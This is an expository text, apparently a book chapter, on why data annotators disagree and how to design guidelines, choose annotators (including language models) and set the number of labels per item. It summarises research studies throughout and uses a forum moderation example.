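The two annotators in the earlier agreement table disagreed on 30 of 200 comments, 15 in each direction, which is what slips would produce. If the first annotator had flagged 28 of those 30 comments and the second only two, raw agreement would still be 85%, but slips could hardly explain the uneven split. The first annotator would almost certainly be applying a broader rule. An even split is less conclusive, because each annotator may be following a private rule and flagging kinds of comment that the other does not.

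Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) show in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* that agreement can fall sharply during a project even when the overall score is high. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement over the whole project was 0.76 on a version of kappa, which counts as excellent by convention, but it fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last.

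Pairs of annotators split between "negative" and "neutral" 1,448 times, compared with 420 times for the next most common disagreement. The researchers attribute this to indirect and ironic political commentary. Under the guidelines, factual statements about bad events were neutral and explicit judgements were negative. This rule is hard to apply to irony because the judgement is implicit.

Ambiguous tweets don't explain why agreement fell, though, and agreement hardly varied with tweet length. Two of the students gave increasingly long runs of the same label, which suggests they were paying less attention. The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart.

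Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time share a context and similar energy levels. The students may also have sat together and talked, which the labelling tool could not have prevented, although it hid their answers from one another. The near-perfect agreement may therefore be the figure that most needs explaining. Later batches also had longer gaps between annotators, which makes it hard to separate the effect of timing from that of fatigue.

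### Looking for blocks of dissent

Annotators who follow a private rule repeatedly disagree with the same people on the same kind of item, whereas careless mistakes are scattered across the data. To find annotators with such rules, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate an agreement score for every pair of annotators and group those who tend to agree, a method they describe in *Beyond Majority Voting*. It needs no information about the annotators beyond anonymous IDs. For example, it sorted 11 annotators of Nigerian Pidgin texts into three groups.

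Belay and colleagues designed the groups for training models, and using them to diagnose disagreement takes some care. The method takes the number of groups from the smallest number of annotators on any item, so it will produce three groups even if all the annotators follow the same rule.

Overall agreement can also hide a conflict over a rule that affects few items. Suppose Anna and Ben follow opposite rules for quoted insults. They label 1,000 comments, including 50 quoted insults, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time. They will disagree on about 41 of the quoted insults and 171 of the other 950 comments, so their overall agreement is 79%, barely below the 82% between Ben and Carol. But quoted insults make up 5% of the comments and 19% of the disagreements, so the owners would find the problem by breaking disagreements down by type of comment. If there are real differences between groups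 of annotators, methods such as *NUTMEG* (2025) can reduce noise while preserving those differences.

### Reading the disputed items

Someone eventually has to read the comments, and the annotators can help. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. They later reviewed their own labels and explanations, then one another's. They reported errors in their own work on 188 of 500 items and in their peers' work on 258. Some of the extra rejections by peers are probably differences in interpretation, since annotators can usually recognise their own slips afterwards.

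One disagreement can also cause several others. If two annotators disagree about whom a comment attacks, their answers to every later question about the target may differ too. *ToxiREX* marks these later differences as conditional disagreements and leaves them out of the percentages. Its review covered only 47 of 499 English comments, and annotators had already agreed on the opening questions for all 47, including whether the comment might be toxic. Its finding that many differing answers were compatible may therefore not hold for harder disputes.

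Doing this reading on a small pilot takes less work. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had all ten annotators label about 50 items per dataset, answered their questions and revised the guidelines before the main round. Agreement afterwards still ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 across seven datasets. The researchers attribute the remaining disagreement to genuine difficulty, but 50 items can't expose every gap in the guidelines. A type of comment that makes up 1% of the forum has a 61% chance of not appearing in a pilot of that size.

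Narrower questions can show where a disagreement starts. The owners could ask Anna and Ben whether the "pathetic liar" comment contains an insult, and whether its writer is insulting anyone. If both answer yes to the first question and no to the second, they agree on the facts and disagree only about the rule.

In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) used nine yes-or-no questions like these to test a scheme for classifying sales arguments. For each question, they looked only at sentences where at least one annotator had answered yes, so that shared "no" answers could not inflate agreement. Disagreement was concentrated in a few questions. Among sentences that fitted any of the three categories of argument, nearly half fitted more than one. A sentence can promise both lower costs and better safety, so annotators who had to choose a single category were bound to disagree.

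### Annotator Policy Models

Asking annotators extra questions takes time, and people are not always good at explaining their decisions. Oesterling and colleagues therefore try to recover each annotator's private rule from the labels alone, and they call the result an Annotator Policy Model.

The first step is to build a vocabulary of factual concepts, which cover what a text mentions, such as weapons, but not whether the mention is harmful. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, listed words and phrases relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and AI answers. The researchers removed near-duplicates and merged related terms ("bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition"), which left 483 concepts. Software then marked which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average.

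The second step is to fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version gives every concept a weight:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + Σ w_c z_c), with every w_c ≥ 0

Here z_c is 1 if concept c is present and 0 otherwise, w_c is its weight, b is a baseline and σ converts the total into a probability. Because no weight is negative, concepts can only make a text look less safe. The other version is a list of rules, and matching any one of them makes a text unsafe. The list fitted to GPT-4o's own labels included one rule for "weaponry" alone and another for "substances" together with "drug consumption methods".

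The third step is to compare two annotators' models and list the concepts or rules that appear in only one of them. On the forum, "insulting words" might appear only in Anna's model and "writer insults someone" only in Ben's.

Oesterling and colleagues tested how accurately the models predicted unseen labels. Five language models annotated BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons and texts from a second safety dataset, WildGuardMix. The last row of the table uses the labels that came with each dataset.

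| Annotator | BeaverTails, weights | BeaverTails, rules | WildGuardMix, weights | WildGuardMix, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Dataset's own labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The paper's summary reports accuracy above 80%, but only five of the twenty figures for language models exceed that. On BeaverTails, the policy models got 17% to 29% of labels wrong, while pairs of language models disagreed on only 10% to 20% of texts. Another annotator's labels would therefore often predict an annotator's labels better than that annotator's own policy model. The rule lists also missed many unsafe texts. On BeaverTails, they caught 47% of the texts that Qwen3-4B had marked unsafe.

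A second test used two synthetic annotators with known rules. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when it played "Alice" and drugs as safe when it played "Bob". The concepts found only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons. These results matched the rules, but the test was easy because the annotators differed greatly and the vocabulary contained many drug and weapon terms.

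In the third test, the researchers checked whether the models had identified what the annotators were responding to. GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that led a policy model to label them unsafe, and the researchers looked at whether the annotator changed its label too. The annotator and its policy model agreed on most of the edited texts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some edits changed a lot at once. One turned instructions for posting a bomb into instructions for posting a gift, which would satisfy almost any safety rule. Other edits only added a note that the text was fictional.

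### What the DICES raters were judging

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to people. In the DICES dataset, 123 raters each read the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot, and judged whether the chatbot's reply was safe. For this dataset, they added concepts about who did what, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to labels from safety experts.

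Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because of the user's message, even when the chatbot had replied safely. The researchers class this as an operational failure. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and others when it asked follow-up questions that invited more discussion of a harmful topic. The experts had marked both kinds of reply safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover either, so the researchers class both as ambiguity.

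These discoveries are useful, and an agreement score would not have revealed any of them. But the rules alone are not enough for the classification. A rater whose labels depend on the user's message may have misunderstood the task, or may think that a friendly reply to a hateful message is itself harmful. The same rule would fit both cases, so the project's owners would have to ask the rater.

The line between ambiguity and values is blurred. When the researchers compared individual raters with the experts, they counted deflection as ambiguity. When they compared generations, they found a rule specific to millennials that covered a chatbot kindly changing the subject after a user argued that the Earth is flat, and they presented this as a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a policy often means making a choice about values. A practical test is to state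 the rule clearly and see how annotators respond. If Anna stops flagging quoted insults once the owners allow them, the wording was probably the problem. If she understands the new rule and still thinks it is wrong, the disagreement is about values.

The method also depends on its vocabulary. If the forum's list contained "insulting words" but no concept for who was insulting whom, it could not express Ben's rule, and the comparison might miss the difference between him and Anna. Some rules are also easy to misread. On WildGuardMix, the word "vaccination" alone was enough for GPT-4o's rule list to predict "unsafe", probably because the few texts mentioning vaccination contained misinformation, not because GPT-4o objects to vaccines. Anyone using these rules should read the texts behind them before changing a policy or retraining an annotator.

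| Visible sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator often changes answers on repeats, across all kinds of item | Slips or tiredness | Give feedback, shorten sessions and collect more labels |
| Long runs of one label, with mistakes on obvious items | Not reading the items | Check the annotator's other work and exclude it if necessary |
| Labels follow the wrong part of the item, such as the user's message | Misunderstanding of the task | Ask what the annotator was judging, explain the task again and relabel |
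| Many annotators change their answers on the same items | Ambiguity in the items | Show more context, drop the items or record the uncertainty |
| Consistent annotators agree on the facts but split over one kind of item | Gap in the guidelines | Choose a rule, write it down and relabel those items |
| The split remains after everyone understands the rule | Difference in values | Decide whose judgement the labels should represent, or keep the groups' labels separate |

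## Writing the question and the guidelines

Before writing a rule about quoted insults, the forum's owners need to decide whether annotators should follow a rule or give their own opinions of such comments. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Under prescriptive guidelines, everyone applies the same rule, whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive annotation collects people's own views, so the dataset works like a detailed opinion survey.

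### One rule or many opinions

The forum's owners can use a prescriptive dataset to train a model that enforces their policy, but they can't use it to learn what their members find abusive, because the annotators kept their own opinions out of the labels. A descriptive dataset can be used to train a model that predicts how opinion will divide over a comment, or how a particular annotator would label it. It is a poor basis for enforcing a policy, because the annotators never saw one.

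Descriptive annotation also requires dozens of annotators per item, perhaps hundreds, to capture a representative spread of opinion. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. When two annotators disagree in a descriptive project, it's hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake. In a prescriptive project, disagreement means that either the guidelines or the way someone applied them needs fixing.

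Many projects never decide whether their labels should record the range of annotators' opinions or apply a single rule. They write a short definition, leave annotators to fill the gaps and keep the majority label. The majority label hides the range of opinion, and it doesn't reflect a single rule because the annotators followed several.

Röttger and colleagues found in an experiment that a short definition achieves little. They split 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

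| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions, and the posts that caused disagreement within each group did not differ systematically. A project that gives its annotators only a couple of sentences of guidance is probably collecting opinions, even if that was not the intention. However, the experiment measured only agreement, not whether the third group applied its guidelines correctly.

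### Asking about facts and asking about violations

A rule can be made precise by breaking it into factual questions and letting software work out the verdict from the answers. The forum could ask "Does this comment contain an insult?" and "Is the writer insulting someone?", then flag every comment that gets a yes to both. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that labels made this way differ from the ones people give when asked directly whether something breaks a rule.

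They invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's dog policy and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule banned three features, and any one was enough for a violation. The dog policy, for example, excluded any dog that was large, poorly groomed or aggressive in appearance. Each setting had 2,000 photos or comments, and 20 Mechanical Turk workers labelled each one in each condition.

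In the factual condition, workers said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. Software then recorded a violation if a worker answered yes for any of the three features. In the other condition, workers read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their judgment.

The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The share of individual items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among meals whose factual labels were already contentious, the share was 63%.

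Some of this gap could arise because three questions give a worker three chances to say yes by mistake. If the chance of a mistaken yes is 5% on each question, about 14% of harmless items become violations, compared with 5% for a single question. Such mistakes can't easily explain why workers also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they were judging violations. But those workers were giving reasons for a verdict, and someone who had just approved a dog had little reason to mark it as large. Balagopalan and colleagues did check the order of the questions on a subsample, and asking about the features first made no significant difference to the verdicts.

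The gap remained when a third group answered the factual questions with the setting described. This group tested whether workers who saw the rule answered differently only because they had more context, since a skirt may seem short for an office but not for a night out. For meals and dogs, the added context did not significantly change the factual labels. For comments, it increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

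Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone, whereas a wrong description is only a factual error. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

The difference carried over to trained models. The researchers trained a standard image network and a small language model on factual labels and on direct verdicts, then tested them on new items labeled with direct verdicts. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to a larger language model raised accuracy by 2.1%, while training the small one on direct verdicts raised it by 5.5%. Results for comments varied a lot between runs, so the comparison matters more than the exact figures.

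As expected, models do better when their training and test labels come from the same question. The useful finding is how much they lose when the questions differ. That loss may be smaller on ordinary data, because the researchers had picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present. Even so, the forum should get its training labels by asking "Does this comment break the rule?" The narrower questions are still useful for finding out where Anna and Ben disagree.

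The question also has to specify how much text a label covers. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Interruptions made single sentences hard to label, so the team switched to longer passages, which they expected to improve agreement. But a remark that a lawyer repeated three times then counted only once, although the repetition was part of what influenced the listeners.

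### How much to write down

The detailed guidelines for hateful posts worked well, but extra text doesn't always help. For *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 annotators outline medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Some annotators received a minimal description, some received a longer one with counterexamples and unusual cases, and others received the longer text with pictures.

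The longer text alone brought no significant improvement. Adding pictures reduced severe errors, in which the outline missed the instrument completely, by between 14% and 52% at all five annotation providers. Most of the benefit came on difficult images. The annotators presumably struggled to recognise instruments in poor light, and a paragraph of text does little to help with that. People labelling hateful posts had a different problem, because they could read the posts but needed someone to decide which ones counted as hateful.

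Guidelines on a contested subject require many of those decisions. Harvey and colleagues describe a trade-off between covering everything and keeping the guidelines readable. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) give up readability. They write a long rule document for each category, with AI help, and have language models apply it. Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, so they have an interest in the method doing well.

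Their harassment document has over 300 lines in ten parts, including definitions, worked examples and rulings on edge cases. A conversation counts as harassment only if it has a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behaviour. It also requires two labels, one for what the user is trying to do and one for what appears in the conversation. That distinction would suit the forum, since a post that quotes an insult contains abusive words without any intent to abuse.

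Four people used the full documents to label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing language models. Berlin and Swanda then compared three of these people with three language models given the same documents. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 each trio did not all agree on when judging intent.

| Category | Three people | Three language models |
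|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Only non-violent crime shows a large gap, of roughly 118 conversations against 33. For harassment the difference comes to about two conversations.

Berlin and Swanda examined 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and found that the people made two kinds of mistakes. They treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so when they filed a conversation under financial harm, they didn't also mark it as non-violent crime. They also reacted to alarming words without checking for the required elements, for example by marking a death threat as harassment when it had no identifiable target.

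Berlin and Swanda argue that documents this long exceed what people can hold in mind, but one of their examples suggests a simpler explanation for much of the gap. The document lists piracy as a crime, yet three of the four annotators didn't flag a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and there were about 100 similar cases. If the fourth annotator was in the trio, piracy alone could account for most of the 118 splits. Those who didn't flag the request may have had a private rule that piracy isn't really a crime, and a short conversation might have corrected it.

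Models that apply a guideline document consistently will also repeat its mistakes. The first harassment document excluded political criticism of public figures, and labels based on it missed 65% of the harassment in HarmBench. All four people had flagged 23 of the 26 missed conversations, many of which were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. After several revisions to the document, the labels still missed 48%.

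The same caution applies to the paper's most impressive result. On ordinary chatbot conversations, the long documents cut disagreement between pairs of strong models from as many as 47 per 1,000 to under 3. But under the harassment document, labellers may flag a conversation only when every required element is unambiguously present, and labellers who rarely flag anything will nearly always agree. The forum's spammer likewise gets high agreement by always clicking "allowed".

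Long documents can also contradict themselves. The three strongest models still disagreed 191 times, and in most of the cases the researchers checked by hand, each model had relied on a different passage of the same document. In more than 20 of the disagreements, a rule against slurs conflicted with an exception for educational use, much as in the forum's problem with quoted insults.

### Examples that annotators copy

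Pictures improved the surgical labels, and worked examples can improve text labels, but annotators may copy features of an example that have nothing to do with the rule. In the 14 datasets that *Don't Blame the Annotator* examined, an average of 73% of the sample questions in the instructions shared one pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions that workers then wrote.

To check that the examples were responsible, the researchers collected questions from ten graduate students, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions about event duration written with examples and 38% of those written without. In a task about identifying whom a text refers to, "what is the name" appeared in 32% and 8%, respectively.

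Adding more examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In five datasets whose instructions had relatively many examples, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions. The paper recommends varied examples, perhaps with a different random selection for each annotator.

These workers wrote items, and the study didn't test people who only choose labels, but a similar effect seems likely. If every example of a violation in the forum's guidelines contains a swear word, annotators may start treating swearing as the rule. Pairs of similar comments with opposite labels would make that mistake less likely. For example, the owners could put "You are a pathetic liar" under "violates" and "He called me a pathetic liar" under "allowed".

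### Revising the guidelines

The first draft of the guidelines will miss some cases, so the owners should test it on a small pilot, collect the disputes, rule on them and relabel every comment that a ruling affects. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) followed the first three of these steps. Two experienced English teachers labelled batches of 114, 114 and 228 items, discussing disagreements and updating the guidelines after each batch. Agreement rose from each batch to the next, and the largest gain followed a major rewrite of one section. Since the same two people labelled every batch, some of the improvement may have come from their conversations rather than the guidelines. Asking a newcomer to label items using only the written guidelines would test them better.

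Disputed items are most useful when someone labels them and explains their choice. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied guidelines that two experts had refined over six months for classifying what maths tutors do. The researchers had six language models label 6,595 tutor remarks using the experts' earliest version, and looked for where the models disagreed. They then tried three ways for the experts to help a language model rewrite the guidelines.

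| Guidelines | Match with experts' labels |
|---|---|
| Experts' earliest version | 53.4% |
| Experts edit a model's proposed changes | 53.7% at best |
| Experts' version after six months | 57.8% |
| Experts answer general questions about the rules | 60.5% at best |
| Experts label 120 disputed remarks and give reasons | 64.9% |

Having the experts edit the model's proposed changes achieved almost nothing. The changes were guesses at how to settle each dispute, and the experts had to correct them. Labelling with reasons took each expert under three hours, but they already had six months of experience with the task, so it will probably take longer on a new project.

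The final step, relabelling, is easy to neglect. In that project the experts never revisited a label once they had agreed on it, even when the guidelines changed. Some of the labels used for scoring may therefore follow old guidelines, which could make the six-month version look worse than it is.

Correcting only the disputed labels isn't enough either. Suppose the forum hires more annotators, half of whom share Anna's rule and half Ben's, and sends each quoted insult to two of them at random. Even if nobody makes a mistake in applying their rule, about half the quoted insults will get conflicting labels, a quarter will get two "allowed" labels and a quarter will get two "violates" labels. If the owners then decide to allow quoted insults but correct only the conflicts, the last quarter will stay wrongly marked as violations because both annotators chose that label.

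The owners therefore need to find every quoted insult, not just the disputed ones. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline applies to each item, and that software then convert the guideline into a class. In the paper's test, one pair of annotators did this for 200 news sentences, choosing from 12 guidelines for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. They chose different guidelines for 115 sentences, but for 66 of those both choices gave the same class, so more than half of their disagreements would not have shown up in ordinary labels.

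The records slowed labelling to about 150 minutes per batch of 100 sentences, compared with 60 for a pair who labelled in the usual way. But that pair reported relying more and more on their own criteria.

Hiding the classes also brings back the problem with factual questions, because annotators describe an item without judging it. The forum could instead ask annotators for their verdict first and the relevant rule second. Ruggeri and colleagues object that annotators may then choose a rule to fit their verdict. That would make the rules weaker evidence of how people reason, but they would still help the owners find the comments that a new ruling affects.

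Each revision needs its own check, because fixing one error can cause others. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) revised guidelines using ten documents with reference labels. The first revision reduced one type of error from seven cases to one but also produced new false positives. The forum should test each ruling both on the comments it was meant to fix and on comments that the old guidelines handled correctly.

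### Whose views a rule leaves out

Tighter guidelines raise agreement partly by overruling annotators, some of whom may be right. Röttger and colleagues accept that choosing one rule can disregard minority views, especially if marginalised people have no say in the choice. They cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If the people who write the guidelines share that tendency, a strict rule could make every annotator repeat it, and the high agreement would make the biased labels look reliable.

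If the rule is left vague, a majority vote or the most productive annotator still overrules the minority, and nobody has to defend the result. Röttger and colleagues argue that a written rule at least lets people see what the project decided and challenge it.

This is a good reply only if people can read the rule, and often they can't. Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of recent medical image analysis competitions reported no labelling instructions, although the organising society asks for them in its reporting guideline. Berlin and Swanda keep their rule documents private because the examples could be misused. The public learned of Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators through a whistleblower.

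People who quote insults are often reporting abuse, so the forum's owners should hear from them before deciding whether to remove such comments. The owners could run a small descriptive survey, asking a few dozen members about a few quoted insults, to see how much they disagree. They could then choose a rule, publish it with the survey results and have annotators apply it.

Annotators should also have a place to record objections. In *Hype or not?* (2025), three researchers labelled promotional words in biomedical writing, and one looked for justified uses of exaggerated adjectives, contrary to the guidelines. After discussion, the three still disagreed about "emerging" and "latest", and the project concluded that its guidelines were insufficient for those words. If Anna thinks the new rule is wrong, a comment box lets her say so while she applies it. Without one, she can only object by labelling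 against the rule, which would look like an error.

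## Choosing annotators and the number of labels per item

Once the forum's owners have settled their rule on quoted insults, they have to decide whom to pay for labels and how many people should label each comment.

### Experts and crowdworkers

The case for cheap non-expert labels goes back to *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), for which Snow, O'Connor and colleagues bought 21,690 labels on Mechanical Turk for under $26. Ten workers labelled each item in five language tasks. In one task, they rated headlines that six experts had already rated for emotions such as anger and joy. On average, the combined ratings of four workers agreed with the experts' ratings as well as a single expert's did, although even ten workers fell short when rating fear. In another task, nine out of ten workers correctly rejected the reference label for the word "president" in one sentence.

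Models trained on one worker's rating per headline also beat models trained on a single expert's ratings on five of the seven scales. Snow and colleagues suggest that a set of ratings from several workers dilutes each person's bias. That is a reason to cap how many forum comments Anna can label.

Snow and colleagues treated the experts' view as the target and measured how many workers it takes to match it. This makes sense if workers and experts judge by the same criteria and workers make more mistakes. If the two groups judge by different criteria, adding workers only gives a more precise estimate of what workers think.

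In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. On MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

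Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because items on which both groups are unanimous tend to be easier. But two pairs of experts would also differ sometimes. MultiPref has only one pair of experts per item, so it can't show directly how much of the gap comes from expertise.

Both groups nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order because most of the reversals cancelled out, which was partly luck. Two of the models were only 0.8 percentage points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places, and Jha puts the chance of any change in the ranking at 28%. With the same range of scores, that chance would be 86% for ten models and 99.97% for twenty. These projections assume that changing the annotators shifts each model's score independently, which is hard to check with six models.

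A stable ranking offers little reassurance to someone who trains on the individual labels. Expertise can lower the error rate, as when a doctor spots a wrong dose that a crowdworker misses. It can also change what a model learns to predict. If experts prefer accurate answers and crowdworkers prefer readable ones, a model will learn whichever preference its labels contain. The forum's moderators are the experts for a model that enforces the policy, because they know it best, but the members are the experts for a model that predicts what members find hurtful.

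### Language models as annotators

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) compared crowdworkers with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 as a source of training labels for detecting hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Six crowdworkers labelled 3,800 comments for $316, with one label per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments for about $4 and a larger set of 24,774 for $28. The researchers trained four small language models on each set of labels and tested them on comments with three or six human labels each. The scores below are F1 averaged over the two classes.

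| Model trained | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

For the same number of labels, GPT-5.2's were about as useful as the crowdworkers' for three of the models and more useful for ModernGBERT. GPT-5.2's main advantage was price, since more than six times as many labels cost a tenth as much. The extra labels made german-bert worse, for no obvious reason. If anything, the test favoured the crowdworkers, because the same six people also supplied its reference labels.

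The wording of the task affected how many comments GPT-5.2 flagged as hostile. It flagged 30.2% when asked a single question, and 21.8% when asked first whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The crowdworkers answered the same two questions, and 21.7% of the comments in the human-labelled evaluation set were hostile.

Models trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more confident in their errors than models trained on human labels. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a predicted probability above 0.9, compared with 2% to 14% for the human-label models. A likely reason is that a single consistent annotator produces few of the conflicting labels that pull probabilities towards 0.5. If the forum sends only uncertain predictions to its moderators, they will see fewer of these errors.

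Jha tested three open language models as judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed the judges' preference on 24% to 45% of items, so a project using such judges should run every comparison in both orders.

### What a panel of models is worth

Hakimi and colleagues also tried a second language model, Qwen3.5, and other ways of running both models. All four versions flagged comments about border control more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points, so adding Qwen3.5's labels would not have corrected GPT-5.2's on that topic.

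Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such shared errors cost. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, judging whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people served as the reference label. Kohli calculated the correlation between each two models' errors and put the average, φ, into a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

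effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models are equivalent to nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated (φ = 0), and to one vote if their errors are perfectly correlated (φ = 1). The average φ was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

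People's errors are correlated too, since some items are hard for everyone. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the 100 available and estimated that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 on the same data.

Models learn from much the same text, and developers train them in similar ways, so the models probably follow similar private rules. When all nine of Kohli's models were wrong, 51% of the mistakes were pairs wrongly labeled as contradictions, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions.

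Using models from different developers has limited benefit because their errors are still correlated. In Kohli's data, the error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The gap was wider in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels e-commerce data, where the correlations were 0.53 and 0.34, but its 21 model set-ups were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to 3.5.

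A panel of models is an even poorer substitute for an opinion survey. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the share of 32 models that called a comment toxic with the share of people who did. The panel's share was about as accurate as an estimate from 1.5 randomly chosen people. On three tasks like Kohli's, the panel was worth between 2.3 and 3.75 people.

This is consistent with the TikTok result, in which one model's label was worth roughly as much as one crowdworker's. But it means that the money saved by using a language model is better spent on labelling more comments, or on human annotators, than on labels from more models.

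### More labels per item, or more items

Suppose an odd number n of people label an item, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, i) pⁿ⁻ⁱ (1 − p)ⁱ, for i from 0 to (n − 1)/2

Here i is the number of wrong labels, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose who gives them. If three annotators are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

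| Accuracy of one annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Suppose the forum can afford 3,000 labels from annotators who are right 70% of the time. Labelling 3,000 comments once gives about 2,100 right labels and 900 wrong ones. Labelling 1,000 comments three times and taking the majority label for each gives about 784 right labels and 216 wrong ones. The second dataset is more accurate, at about 78% instead of 70%, but has a third as many comments.

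For training, a larger dataset with fewer labels per comment is often better, because the model itself combines the labels of similar comments. Suppose 1% of comments are of one kind and share the same true label. The forum gets 30 labels on them whether it labels 30 comments once or ten comments three times each. If it counts the 30 single labels, the majority answer is wrong about 1.2% of the time. If it takes a majority vote on each of the ten comments and then counts comments, the answer is wrong about 2.7% of the time, because each vote discards how close it was. The 30 comments are also more varied. Test sets need a separate budget, since a wrong reference label directly distorts the measured score.

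Repeat labels can still be worthwhile when annotators are poor or items are scarce. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, simulated annotators on 12 datasets. In the mushroom dataset, when annotators were right 60% of the time and 100 mushrooms already had labels, relabelling those mushrooms improved the model more than labelling new ones. When annotators were right 80% of the time and only 50 mushrooms had labels, labelling new ones worked better. New items help most while the model is still improving quickly with more data.

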